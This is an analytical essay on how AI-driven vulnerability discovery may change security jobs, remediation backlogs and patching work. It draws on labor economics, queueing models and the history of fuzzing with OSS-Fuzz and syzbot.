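*Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, which Bruce Schneier wrote with Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron in October 2025, describes how automation could spread to the later steps. It lays out four overlapping phases and calls all of them speculation.

At first, AI makes researchers more productive and lets less skilled people do work that used to need an expert. The essay compares this to IDA Pro, a tool that let more people do reverse engineering, the slow work of figuring out what a program does without its source code. Next, large organizations make using the research tools a routine operation, which Schneier and his co-authors call VulnOps. This phase creates work because somebody has to run the operation.

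In the third phase, software makers build discovery into the process of writing code, and AI repairs flaws before the software ships. Human work could fall sharply, because if a flaw never leaves the developer's computer, nobody has to report it, negotiate a disclosure date, publish an update or install one on thousands of machines. The work per flaw might then fall by much more than the time saved in writing the patch.

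The last phase is a "self-healing network", in which organizations find and patch flaws in the software they run without waiting for its maker. Schneier develops this idea further in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (April 2026), where he imagines AI writing custom programs on demand, some of which users delete after a single use. In his scenario, agents continually scan whatever is running, write patches and test them on an AI-generated copy of the network. If that worked, it would remove much of the testing that now makes large organizations slow to install updates.

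Schneier presents this as the optimistic case and lists what could prevent it. He isn't confident that AI will patch flaws as easily as it finds them, because repairs often require broader testing and a better understanding of the whole system. Software makers control when patches come out, so license agreements would have to change before customers could patch the software themselves. Many older products, such as internet-connected cameras and industrial controllers, have no security team, and some can't accept a patch at all. Ptacek makes the same point about hospitals and regional banks, where someone may have to drive to a machine and press a button.

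These obstacles are smallest for new software and largest for old equipment. The hours people spend on each flaw could therefore fall to nearly zero at a company that writes and runs its own online service, while a hospital's IT staff could get no relief for years.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, told a conference that AI could repair flawed code so thoroughly that breaches become uncommon. SC Media's *Expert says AI could make cybersecurity teams obsolete* quotes her prediction that AI "will lead to the end of cybersecurity," provided that people build, deploy and govern it securely. According to Security Boulevard's *The Treatment Was Successful. Unfortunately the Patient Died* (2026), she reasons that the security industry exists largely because companies keep shipping insecure software, and that developers will write better code once AI reliably exposes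 their mistakes. Schneier, by contrast, expects attackers who can't find flaws in code to turn to deceiving users and stealing passwords, which would keep security staff employed, though not in work on software flaws.

### How long does it take to approve a fix?

Many practitioners reply that people will have to stay involved because machines lack context and can't take responsibility. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine argues that real business risk rarely comes from a single, obvious flaw. TechTrenches, an engineering newsletter, says an engineer still has to check whether each machine-generated claim is real. It cites a survey by the software company Lightrun in which 200 engineering leaders reported that 43 percent of AI-generated code changes needed manual debugging in production even after passing tests. Self-healing networks make responsibility harder to assign. If a customer's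 agent patches a vendor's product and the product then fails, the vendor can reasonably refuse to support it.

Thacker says every limit people cite, including missing context, resembles what they said about AI code generation two years earlier. He says he has seen agents find errors in business logic and complex chains of flaws, though less consistently than people do. He expects the remaining flaws to be those that depend on how a business operates and what its developers were thinking, and he thinks more bug hunters will compete for this shrinking pool. Companies can also give a model some of the missing context by sharing design documents and old discussions.

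The argument about responsibility is stronger, but it guarantees only that some person approves the fix. It doesn't say how long that takes, and the number of hours is very sensitive to this. Take the earlier market of 100 fixed flaws at 40 human hours each, with an elasticity of 1.5 and a machine fee worth 5 hours of wages. If AI does everything except one hour of human approval, the price falls from 40 hours of wages to 6. The number of flaws that buyers pay to have fixed is then

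100 × (40/6)^1.5 ≈ 1,721

If a person needs one hour to approve each fix, the total is 1,721 hours, down 57 percent from the original 4,000, even though buyers pay for 17 times as many fixes. If approval takes five hours, the price is 10 and buyers pay for 800 fixes, which again takes 4,000 hours. Any approval time below five hours makes the total smaller than it was before AI. If fixes need no human time, the total is zero however elastic demand is. A machine that did nearly all the work would probably cost more than the assumed fee, which would reduce the number of fixes.

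The amount of human work could hold steady if each fix gets a careful half-day review, but not if it gets only a quick approval. Employers will be tempted to settle for quick approvals, especially if the AI is usually right. Katie Moussouris, who oversaw the first bug bounty programs at Microsoft and the Pentagon, told The Stack that security is the "canary in the coal mine" for AI taking over human jobs. She thinks detection still needs people, but that researchers will have to fight to stay involved. If she's right, companies and regulators will have a large say in how much human review remains, whatever the models can do.

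### Two kinds of clerk

The second view starts from a puzzle about computers and office work. Around 1980, accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did a lot of routine record-keeping that computers could take over, but by 2018 the two jobs had changed in different ways. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, estimate the changes in the United States as follows, with wages adjusted for inflation.

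| Occupation | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Hourly wage, 1980 | Hourly wage, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

David Autor and Neil Thompson, both at MIT, explain the difference by which tasks computers left for people to do. Accounting software took over filing and simple arithmetic, the easy parts of an accounting clerk's job. Clerks then spent more of their time resolving discrepancies, fewer people could do the job, and those who could earned more. Computers took over the hardest parts of an inventory clerk's job, such as tracking stock and calculating prices. That left counting and shelving, which many more people could do, and wages fell as they entered the occupation.

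Their model assumes that workers can do any task that requires less expertise than they have, but none that requires more. It also assumes that tasks come in bundles, so each worker in an occupation has to do everything the machine doesn't. Automating the task that requires the most expertise therefore opens the occupation to less expert workers, while automating the one that requires the least leaves a job that only more expert workers can do.

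To test this, Autor and Thompson compared task descriptions for 303 occupations in the late 1970s and in 2018. They measured expertise by how rare and specialized the words in each description were. *Beyond Job Displacement*, a shorter essay on the same research (Autor and Thompson, 2026), reports that a rise of one standard deviation in the expertise an occupation required went with an 18 percent rise in wages. Employment fell as required expertise rose. Separately from expertise, occupations that gained tasks also gained workers.

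The model assumes that demand for an occupation's output has an elasticity above one, but Autor and Thompson acknowledge that accounting clerk jobs may instead have declined simply because businesses had all the bookkeeping they wanted. Bessen explains the decline of cloth-making jobs the same way. Wage and employment figures for one occupation can't show which explanation is right.

### What finding flaws was to each job

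Autor and Thompson point out that the same task can be easy in one occupation and expert work in another. Proofreading, for example, is a side task for a professor and a specialty for an editorial assistant. Finding flaws is likewise a side task in some security jobs and the specialty in others, so automating it should affect those jobs differently.

A penetration tester breaks into a client's systems, with permission, and reports how. For a typical tester, finding the way in is the most expert part of the job. The rest is agreeing on the scope, running standard checks, writing the report and explaining it to the client. If AI finds the way in, many more people could do the rest, and testers would face more competition and lower pay, as inventory clerks did.

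Elite researchers are probably closer to the accounting clerks. PentesterLab (2026), a training company, says that finding a previously unknown flaw has always taken expertise, luck and resilience. An agent that can try thousands of times without tiring makes the last two much easier to supply. Ptacek estimates that researchers spend 80% of their time on jigsaw puzzles and 20% on computer science. Automating the puzzles leaves only the computer science, which is the hard part. But demand for the researchers' results would have to grow fivefold to keep them all fully employed, so the group will probably become smaller and better paid.

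One researcher Ptacek consulted thinks the very best human researchers will keep an edge over AI because many techniques have never been written down for models to learn. Root Evidence's *AI and the Artisan Vulnerability Researcher* makes a similar longer-term forecast. Its author entered the field around 2000, when a small group of people found almost every flaw in web applications by hand. Tools later made those discoveries routine. He expects AI to remove the easy flaws over a decade or more, after which vulnerability research will again be rare, specialized work.

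An application security engineer helps a company's developers write safer software. Reviewing code for flaws takes much of the engineer's time but isn't usually the hardest part of the job. The engineer also has to judge which flaws threaten the business, choose designs that prevent whole groups of them, and persuade a busy team to delay a release. Automating the search should make this job more demanding and better paid. It should also add tasks, since each new finding needs a decision. The skill-mix argument is most favorable to this role, at least until models can make those decisions too.

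A junior analyst runs scanners, sorts the results and passes the worrying ones to someone senior. The sorting is routine for the senior colleague but is the most expert part of the junior's job. If AI does the sorting, the junior's remaining work is close to clerical. Elgan's article for IBM, *Is AI saving jobs… or taking them?*, reports a forecast by the research firm Gartner that by 2028 generative AI will remove the need for specialized education from half of entry-level cybersecurity positions. In Autor and Thompson's model, that would open the job to more people at lower pay. The model is less useful if so few tasks remain that an employer gives them to the senior analyst and closes the junior position. Job postings by seniority should eventually show which is happening.

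Bounty hunters fit the model worst, because they sell a single task. An employee whose job is partly automated still has the rest of it, but a freelancer who is paid only for finding a common type of flaw has nothing left to sell once a company's own agent finds it first. SecurityWeek (2026) reports that in April Google lowered its bounties for flaws in the Chrome browser and raised them for Android, citing AI as the reason for both changes.

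Automation's effect on a job can also reverse over time. Autor and Thompson use the example of Amazon's warehouses, where software first took over the thinking and left people to fetch and carry. Robots are now starting to take over the carrying, which could leave fewer, more technical jobs. The opposite could happen to security engineers, who could gain from AI that finds flaws and then lose out once it can also judge and repair them.

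### What replaces the lost work

*After the Buggy Whip*, an essay from CERIAS, Purdue University's security research center, applies the idea of new tasks to the whole field. Around 1900, New York had roughly 100,000 working horses, and an international conference on the manure gave up after three days. Cars soon solved the problem and ended the trade in carriages and buggy whips, but they also created work in car repair, road building, motels and insurance that nobody at the conference would have predicted.

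The essay compares penetration testing to cleaning the stables. It argues that this work exists because software makers keep shipping predictable defects, and that AI will therefore disrupt it first. It predicts growth in security architecture, defenses against social engineering, digital forensics, intrusion detection and response, formal verification (proving mathematically that a program meets its specification) and the use of decoys to deceive attackers. It also argues that penetration testers' training makes them some of the best people to develop these areas.

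The historical examples are all cases in which the wider field survived, so they can't show how often that happens. The list also mixes work that prevents flaws, such as architecture and verification, with work that mostly deals with attacks and their aftermath, such as forensics and defenses against social engineering. If testers move into forensics, the number of security jobs could hold steady while the hours spent finding and fixing flaws fall.

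Autor and Thompson agree that new kinds of expertise will appear, but they are less hopeful that displaced workers will benefit. Displaced factory workers rarely became programmers, and new work usually goes to people other than those who lost their jobs. Penetration testing is much closer to designing secure systems than factory work was to programming, so CERIAS may be right about testers who already understand how systems are built. Those who mainly ran standard tools have more to learn, and formal verification requires mathematics that few testers have needed.

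### Where the seniors come from

If AI changes which skills employers want, they will need more people who can judge unfamiliar flaws, and most people with that skill learned it by handling many ordinary ones. Checking hundreds of reports teaches junior staff to recognize when a flaw is more or less dangerous than it first appears. Automating that work may save employers money at first but later leave them with too few experienced people.

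Bug bounties have been another way into security work. Just over half of the hunters on the bounty platform Bugcrowd are between 18 and 24, and people under 18 are one of the fastest-growing groups, according to a company report cited by IT Brew. Many beginners start with common, well-understood flaws. AI agents found these first too, though they can now find far subtler ones. HackerOne found in 2025 that 78 percent of the valid reports from automated "hackbots" concerned cross-site scripting, a common flaw that lets an attacker use a website to run malicious code in a visitor's browser (*How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security*).

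New tools have removed beginners' work before without ending the supply of experts. People who learned reverse engineering with IDA Pro skipped much of the manual labor and started on harder problems sooner. AI also produces plenty of practice material. A junior could reproduce a model's finding, write down a verdict and compare it with a senior colleague's. They might learn faster this way than by waiting for interesting reports.

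But this kind of training no longer happens as a by-product of necessary work, so somebody has to pay for the junior's time and the senior's, and the trainee may then take a job elsewhere. Valsorda notes that even for open-source projects, training newcomers who might leave after a month or two isn't always worth it. Each employer can reasonably prefer to hire people someone else has trained, but if they all do, the industry will be short of trained people.

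The worry also depends on how far automation goes. If Easterly is right, the industry won't need many senior engineers, so a broken training route will matter little. If models remain poor at judging impact and repairing old systems, the broken route will matter a great deal, but not immediately, because the people who trained before 2025 are still working. An employer that stopped hiring juniors in 2026 might not notice a problem until its senior engineers began to leave in the 2030s.

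## The case that known flaws pile up while staffing stays flat

A company can confirm a flaw, record it, rate its severity and still release the product without fixing it. If most companies do this, AI discovery will greatly increase the work that needs doing but add little paid work and few jobs, and the backlog of unfixed flaws will grow.

The backlog is already large in some places. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) shows that by 2 November the company had reported 5,087 findings to open-source maintainers and knew of 629 fixes, about 12 percent. Some of those reports were only days old, and 3,225 had gone out without an outside check, so a few are probably false. There is also a backlog of findings to report. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 of these had reached maintainers. Some of the rest were already known, but Anthropic says many are real flaws that it hasn't had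 the capacity to report.

Companies and governments both report backlogs of unfixed vulnerabilities. A 2026 report by Veracode, which sells code-security tools, found that 82 percent of organizations had burdensome "security debt", meaning accumulated unfixed vulnerabilities (ITPro's *Enterprises still can't get a handle on software security debt*). Michael Duffy, the US government's acting chief information security officer, told the Black Hat conference that the backlog of flaws awaiting repair was larger than ever (E&E News' *Cyber experts warn AI is overwhelming their response to system flaws*).

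### Shipping with known flaws

The fullest argument that this will last comes from Bahman Sistany, an independent researcher in Ottawa. Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, accepts that finding flaws and writing patches are both getting cheaper, but thinks neither cost determines how exposed users are. That depends on which known flaws a company has fixed by the time it releases a product. He wants companies to report remediation coverage at that moment:

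coverage = flaws remediated / flaws identified

A finding counts as identified once someone has confirmed it, checked that it isn't a duplicate and tied it to the release in question, so a noisy scanner doesn't make a company look worse. A flaw counts as remediated only if it is gone from the product, so one that is merely harder to exploit still counts as unfixed.

Suppose a company used to find 100 flaws before each release and fix 60 of them. With AI it finds 400 and fixes 120. The share it fixes falls from 60 to 30 percent, and the number of known flaws in the shipped product rises from 40 to 280, even though the developers fixed twice as many. The earlier release probably contained most of the same flaws, so it wasn't safer. But the company now has a list of them, which is evidence that it knew about them. Sistany considers the list more valuable to an attacker than the source code,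 because someone has already found and confirmed the flaws.

A company can raise its coverage figure by searching less for flaws, for instance by switching off a scanner. Sistany therefore wants each figure published with a description of what the company searched and how, though he admits that the calculation itself can't prevent cheating. He acknowledges that no software maker's coverage at release is publicly known. The closest data he has is on organizations installing patches for flaws already used in attacks. The share of those flaws fully fixed fell from 38 to 26 percent in a year. His argument about software makers is plausible, but he has no direct measurements to support it.

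### Why the costly flaws are left

Fixing 60 percent of known flaws usually takes less than 60 percent of the total work, because teams weigh severity against effort and tend to do the easy fixes first. Sistany argues that the flaws left over are therefore more often architectural, which means they come from how the parts of a system fit together. For example, one service may trust data from another that it should have checked. Fixing this can mean changing both services and everything that relies on them. Those same dependencies make the flaw valuable to attackers. By contrast, an outdated library in code that never runs is easy to replace and useless to an attacker.

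He gives a counterexample himself, a memory error in a parser that accepts data from strangers. A parser is the part of a program that reads incoming files or messages, and such an error is usually easy to fix but very valuable to attackers. Because a flaw's danger doesn't always match the difficulty of fixing it, he claims only that the flaws left unfixed tend to be architectural.

Even the weaker claim matters for labor, because a small share of the flaws can account for most of the hours. Suppose a team knows of 100 flaws, of which 80 take 5 hours each to fix and 20 take 60 hours each, for a total of 1,600 hours. With 700 hours available, it fixes all 80 of the five-hour flaws first, then 5 of the 60-hour ones. It has fixed 85 percent of the flaws, but the remaining 15 need 900 hours, or 56 percent of the original work. If AI then takes over the five-hour fixes, the team can spend its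 700 hours on the 60-hour flaws, but every flaw left over will be a 60-hour one.

Delaying a fix can also add work, because a fix for a product that has already shipped must be released and installed. According to Sistany, a postponed flaw goes back into the queue behind newer work, and people rarely reconsider it. A company can therefore leave a flaw in place for years without anyone deciding to.

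### When findings outrun fixes

Sistany takes the capacity to fix flaws as given. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, works out what happens to the backlog when discovery speeds up and that capacity doesn't. He treats fixing as a queue, in which findings arrive, wait and leave when someone has fixed them. A simplified version needs these quantities:

- U is the number of latent flaws, which exist but which nobody has found.
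- η is the number of new flaws that developers introduce each month.
- λ is the share of latent flaws found each month before AI, and k is the factor by which AI multiplies it.
- θ is the share of discoveries that someone needs to act on.
- μ is the number of flaws the team can fix in a month.
- B is the backlog.

The latent pool gains new flaws and loses those that people or machines find. It also loses χ flaws a month that disappear undiscovered, for instance when developers rewrite or retire old code:

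dU/dt = η − kλU − χ

The backlog gains the discoveries that need action and loses the fixes. While there are enough flaws waiting to keep the team busy, this gives

dB/dt = θkλU − μ

The backlog starts to grow when the first term exceeds the second, which happens when k is above

k_crit = μ / (θλU)

This threshold applies only while U is roughly constant. A large k shrinks the latent pool, so arrivals start to fall. In the long run, the backlog stays under control if average arrivals are below capacity. Faghani distinguishes between the one-time shock of clearing an old pool of flaws and the lasting flow of flaws in new code.

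He also assumes that overload makes triage worse. If findings arrive at L times the rate triage staff can handle, and L is above 1, the quality of their ranking falls to 1/(1 + γ(L − 1)), where γ measures how badly they cope with overload. With γ at 1, twice the manageable load halves the quality. Staff then fix some harmless flaws before dangerous ones, so the same hours of fixing prevent less harm.

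Faghani simulated 260 connected systems over 70 time steps and found that the backlog grew as k rose from 1 to 10. But he chose the parameters himself and did not calibrate them to any real organization. He describes the results as a qualitative check on how the model behaves.

He also simulated dividing a network so that a break-in can't spread easily, as an alternative to fixing flaws. In a network built around a few hubs, at k = 8, the risk score was 0.66 when he doubled fixing capacity, 0.83 when he weakened the connections by 60 percent, and 0.62 when he did both. These figures don't support the claim in his summary that dividing such networks can contain the damage better than faster fixing. Dividing a network also takes labor, mostly from people who don't fix code.

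### A worked example

Suppose a company's software contains 1,200 latent flaws. Each month, developers add 60, people find 5 percent of the pool, which is also 60, and the team can fix 90, so nothing piles up. If every finding needs action and no flaws disappear by themselves, the critical k is 90/60, or 1.5.

AI then raises the discovery rate to 20 percent, so k is 4. Findings jump to a rate of 240 a month. Treating time as continuous, after t months the company has

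U = 300 + 900e^(−0.2t)

latent flaws, and findings arrive at a monthly rate of

60 + 180e^(−0.2t)

Subtracting the 90 monthly fixes and adding up the difference gives the backlog:

B = 900(1 − e^(−0.2t)) − 30t

The backlog peaks at about 480 flaws around month 9, when findings have fallen to 90 a month, and clears around month 30. After that, the team receives about 60 findings a month, as it did before AI, though only 300 flaws remain hidden instead of 1,200.

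If developers also start adding 120 new flaws a month, perhaps because they use AI to write more code, findings never fall below 120 a month and the backlog never clears.

| Month | Findings a month, 60 new flaws | Backlog | Findings a month, 120 new flaws | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 | 0 | 240 | 0 |
| 6 | 114 | 449 | 156 | 599 |
| 9 | 90 | 481 | 140 | 771 |
| 12 | 76 | 458 | 131 | 906 |
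| 30 | 60 | about 0 | 120 | about 1,500 |

The second backlog would have become permanent even without better discovery, because a doubling of new flaws would have pushed findings above 90 a month after about 14 months at the old discovery rate. AI makes this happen sooner and adds the old hidden flaws to the backlog.

If the rate of new flaws stays the same, the hidden pool shrinks from 1,200 to 300, and people have to deal with a one-time surge of 900 additional flaws. Doubling the discovery rate again, to 40 percent, would shrink the pool only to 150. The team would receive 150 additional findings in all, and its backlog would peak at about 23. But a model that finds kinds of flaws no earlier tool could detect would add to the pool of discoverable flaws.

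Faster discovery can still create lasting work if old code used to be retired before anyone found its flaws. Suppose developers add 120 flaws a month and 5 percent of the hidden ones disappear each month as code is retired. If people find another 5 percent each month, the pool holds steady at 1,200, with 60 flaws found and 60 retired, and the workload matches the original example. If the discovery rate rises to 20 percent, findings settle at 96 a month, a permanent increase of 60 percent and slightly more than the team can fix. To tell these cases apart, a company needs to know how many undiscovered flaws it was retiring before AI, as well as how many it was finding.

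### Temporary staff, permanent staff or none

Suppose each person in the example fixes ten flaws a month, so the team has nine people and needed only six before the surge. The team could clear the backlog in 30 months by using its spare time. During that period it would spend half again as many hours fixing flaws, but the company wouldn't hire anyone. To finish sooner, the company could bring in four temporary workers, which would clear the backlog in a little under a year.

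With 120 new flaws a month, the company needs three more permanent staff to stop the backlog growing, and temporary staff could clear the 600 or so flaws that would remain. But an employer might struggle to tell whether it needs permanent or temporary help, because the findings are the same at first in both cases and the backlog is still growing in both after six months. A cautious employer could reasonably wait nine months or more before creating permanent jobs.

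Firefox's early experience looks like a temporary surge in security work. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports 423 security fixes in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code, and others tested the fixes, triaged findings and managed releases. Mozilla describes "a lot of work and long days" and says hidden flaws remain. According to TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic's Mythos AI*, Bobby Holley of Mozilla said the Firefox organization had to reprioritize everything. He also said engineering leaders at very large companies planned to move thousands of engineers onto the same kind of work for about six months.

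This is a problem for any model with a constant μ. An organization that can reassign its developers can multiply its fixing capacity within weeks without changing its headcount. Those developers have to put off other work, and nobody counts that loss as security labor. It's unclear how long they can keep this up.

Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal (2026), in *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing*, provide some evidence that the capacity to fix flaws follows headcount only loosely. They estimated both from the dates when tickets or flaws were opened and resolved. For open-source flaws found by Google's fuzzing service, the estimated number of people fixing them stayed between 221 and 250, while the rate of fixing varied almost ninefold. No staffing records exist to check the headcount estimate.

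Etcibasi and colleagues could check their figures for a logistics company, where staffing stayed near 110 while estimated throughput fell from about 33 tickets a day in 2019 to about 14 in later years. The queue had also shrunk, so throughput may have fallen because there was less to resolve rather than because people slowed down. In 2025 more sensitive detection tools pushed the queue from about 100 to nearly 500, but they left this period out of the analysis, although it would be the interesting one for staffing. The tickets also covered much more than software flaws, including a wave of employees locked out of encrypted laptops.

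Even a company willing to pay may not be able to hire. The blogger robtlee73, in *The Glasswing numbers should change what you do this week*, says the talent pool doesn't exist yet and advises companies to train the people they have. Temporary workers are least useful for architectural flaws, because fixing those requires knowing the whole system, but they could take over routine fixes while the regular staff work on the hard ones. Volunteer projects usually can't do either, and Pesoli and colleagues expect the pressure to be worst there.

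Some companies are even cutting the engineers who could clear the queue, according to Tech Trenches' *AI Finds the Holes*. The article also describes a way to manage with fewer engineers. When a scanner flagged the same third-party library every week, the writer's team removed the library from its product. This raises Faghani's χ and removes known flaws from the backlog. Removing the library takes some work once, but nobody has to triage its flaws again.

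### When it makes sense to wait

A company can have a large backlog without being understaffed. Suppose a fix costs $2,000 of staff time, and an attacker has a 1 percent chance of exploiting the flaw and causing $100,000 of damage. The expected loss is $1,000, so the company saves money by leaving the flaw alone. Most flaws may be like this. VulnCheck found that attackers had used about 1 percent of the CVEs published in 2025, according to Tech Trenches. In June 2026 the incident-response association FIRST forecast that the burden of urgent patching would stay flat if defenders counted only flaws that attackers were using or would probably use soon, Help Net Security reports. In the same forecast, FIRST predicted about 66,000 CVEs for 2026, far fewer than VulnCheck had counted by mid-November.

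In its June directive, CISA (2026) tells US federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and defer lower-risk ones. The ranking depends on whether the affected machine is publicly exposed, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. At one large agency that CISA studied, 1 percent of flaws needed fixing within three days and 60 percent could wait for the next system upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. In the same article, Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's KEV catalogue of exploited flaws, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

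Letting less urgent flaws wait can remove nearly all the need for extra staff. In the worked example with 60 new flaws a month, suppose 60 percent of findings can wait for an upgrade that will happen anyway and will remove them. The surge then starts at 96 urgent findings a month instead of 240, and the urgent backlog never exceeds one or two flaws. If only 30 percent can wait, the urgent backlog peaks at about 160 and takes a year to clear. A company's need for temporary staff may depend more on how it ranks its flaws than on how many it finds.

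But the agency's figures are about installing patches that somebody else has already written. A hospital can wait for the next version of its software only if the manufacturer includes the fix. When the manufacturer postpones the fix, every customer remains exposed.

The case for waiting also weakens as attackers get better tools. If the chance of an attack in the $2,000 example rises from 1 to 3 percent, the expected loss rises to $3,000, and the company should pay for the fix. Former CISA director Jen Easterly warned in July that defenders of widely used, internet-connected products have less and less time to wait for confirmed attacks (Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026)).

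Sistany thinks CISA is right to rank flaws, since agencies can't fix everything, but he objects to the criteria. Most of them estimate how likely someone else is to find and use a flaw, and date from a time when outsiders rarely found flaws. They put a deep architectural flaw in an unexposed system at the bottom of the list, and because the criteria are public, attackers can work out where such flaws are likely to remain. An agency can move a flaw up the list once CISA adds it to the KEV catalogue, but by then someone has already used it in an attack.

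## What fuzzing did to security work

Fuzzing made one kind of flaw easy to find about a decade before language models did. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes, with almost no human attention. People still had to diagnose and fix the flaws it found, so the history of fuzzing is the closest precedent for how easier discovery affects that work.

### How a coverage-guided fuzzer works

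Early fuzzers fed programs purely random data, which rarely gets far because most programs reject malformed input at the first check. AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), a free tool that the security researcher Michał Zalewski released in 2013, made a better method popular. A coverage-guided fuzzer records which parts of the code each input reaches and uses this to choose what to try next. Ding and Le Goues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, describe the loop roughly as follows:

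1. Start with a pool of sample inputs, such as a few valid image files.
2. Pick one and change it slightly, for instance by flipping a bit.
3. Run the program on the changed input, recording which code runs and whether anything goes wrong.
4. If something goes wrong, save the input and report the error.
5. If nothing goes wrong but the input reached new code, add it to the pool. Then return to step 2.

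Step 5 greatly reduces the number of guesses needed. Suppose a program rejects any file that doesn't start with four particular bytes, and checks them one at a time. Blind guessing takes about 4.3 billion attempts on average (256 to the fourth power). A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps the first input that gets byte one right, because that input reaches the second check, and then works on byte two. At about 256 guesses per byte, it needs about 1,000 attempts if each change lands on the byte being checked.

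Many memory errors don't crash a program immediately, so developers usually add sanitizers, which are checks that stop the program when it misuses memory. But a fuzzer still finds only bugs that make the program fail in a detectable way. An ordinary fuzzer won't detect that a website is showing one customer another customer's invoices, because the program doesn't crash.

### Eighteen people for a thousand projects

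In December 2016, Google announced OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes important open-source software. When an input causes a failure, the service checks for duplicates, shrinks the input to the smallest version that still triggers it, and narrows down which code change introduced the bug. It then files a private report and keeps rerunning the input until the failure stops. The report becomes public 90 days after discovery, or 30 days after a fix if that comes sooner.

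Fuzzing automated the search for bugs and much of the triage. Developers still had to write fuzz targets (or harnesses), short functions that pass the fuzzer's data to the code under test. They also had to work out what caused each failure, decide whether it mattered, and write and release the fix.

After five months, the service had found over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects, 264 of them potential vulnerabilities, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* (2017). By May 2025, the totals had reached 50,000 bugs and more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 projects, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* project page. The page credits the service with helping to "identify and fix" them, which suggests the totals leave out anything that nobody fixed.

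Ding and Le Goues found that developers had fixed 78 percent of the 23,907 bugs reported between May 2016 and October 2020. The median fix took 5.3 days, and 90 percent of the fixes came within 90 days. The unfixed bugs had been open for a median of 437 days. Projects therefore tended to fix a bug quickly or leave it open for a long time.

*What Happens When We Fuzz?* (Keller, Meyers and Meneely, 2023) examined 44,102 reports and found an even shorter median of two days from detection to fix, though that figure excludes bugs that nobody fixed. The service classed 21 percent of the bugs as security-related. When the person who introduced a bug could be identified, that person had fixed it only 46 percent of the time, leaving much of the work to others.

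Neither study recorded the hours worked. If each of Google's 50,000 bugs took five hours to diagnose and fix, they would have taken 250,000 hours in total. At 1,600 hours a year, that is about 18 people working full time from OSS-Fuzz's launch until May 2025, spread over 1,000 projects. Even at 25 hours per bug, it would be fewer than 100 people. OSS-Fuzz created work, but rarely enough to justify hiring someone for any one project.

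The work also came in bursts. Ding and Le Goues found that many projects had long quiet periods followed by a sudden wave of reports, which can overwhelm developers. A project in that position has reason to put off other tasks for a few weeks, but not to create a permanent job.

Ding and Le Goues could link only 98 of their 23,907 fuzzing bugs to a CVE entry, so the official CVE totals of those years understate how many flaws developers were already fixing. Some of the later growth in CVEs may reflect better record-keeping.

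### The Linux kernel's backlog

Google also runs syzbot, which has fuzzed the Linux kernel since 2017. Its fuzzer, syzkaller, generates sequences of system calls, the requests programs make to the kernel to open a file or send data. Unlike OSS-Fuzz, syzbot emails its reports to public mailing lists, whether or not the code's maintainers asked for them.

By March 2026, syzbot's dashboard listed 7,705 fixed bugs and 1,598 open ones, a fix rate of 83 percent, slightly higher than Ding and Le Goues found for OSS-Fuzz. But it also listed 20,156 reports as invalid, which include both false alarms and crashes that stopped happening. *Syzbot BoF (2025)*, by Nogikh, Potapenko and colleagues, gives a total of more than 13,500 bugs reported to the mailing lists. Even if all the fixed bugs were among them, only about 57 percent would have been fixed. Some of the others were duplicates, and some were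 probably real flaws that nobody explained.

The clearer difference is in speed. Bai, She and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied 6,946 fixed syzbot bugs and found a median of 35 days from first crash to fix, with 13 percent taking more than a year. On average, about half of that time passed before anyone posted a patch. Visible revisions took 4 percent and the rest of the review 11 percent. The remaining 35 percent came after developers had merged the fix, while syzbot confirmed that the crash had stopped. The median fix changed five lines in one file, so, as with OpenBSD's three-line patch, typing the code accounted for little of the delay.

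The number of open reports has roughly tripled since June 2019, when the kernel developer Eric Biggers sorted about 500 of them by hand in *Open syzbot reports by kernel subsystem*. He wanted developers to be able to find the ones in their area and see which to fix first. A month later, he sent the networking developers a list of 99 that seemed to be theirs (Biggers, 2019, *Reminder*). The Linux news site LWN pointed out that the arrangement was fragile because he was doing this in his spare time (LWN's *Comments on "Dealing with automated kernel bug reports"*). syzbot now sorts reports by subsystem and sends monthly summaries, but developers still have to fix the bugs. Its *Monthly fs report (Jun 2026)* (2026) listed four new file-system bugs and no fixes for the month, with 45 still open and 633 fixed since the start.

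According to Bai and colleagues, the median time to fix a bug stayed at roughly three weeks for six years while the backlog grew. That figure doesn't yet include recent bugs that are taking a long time to fix, but it suggests that maintainers kept promptly fixing the flaws they cared about and let the others accumulate.

### "Not all bugs are worth fixing"

Hellwig (2023), in *Trust and maintenance of file systems*, welcomed syzbot's fuzzing but complained that it finds "a lot of bugs that no one is interested in fixing." Many of the reports involve loading a deliberately corrupted disk, which only a few file systems are designed to withstand. Other file systems have no active maintainer. In the same discussion, Matthew Wilcox said that these have users who care passionately about them but can't maintain them.

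Theodore Tso, a longtime file-system maintainer, gave a fuller defense in July 2026. Most of the syzbot reports he sees are of bugs that require administrator rights or a maliciously altered disk to trigger. He says in *Re: Policy regarding linux-next only changes* that such cases aren't in any threat model that he or the people who control his budget care about (Tso, 2026). In another message, he wrote that "not all bugs are worth fixing" and that anyone who disagrees should persuade companies to fund the work (Tso).

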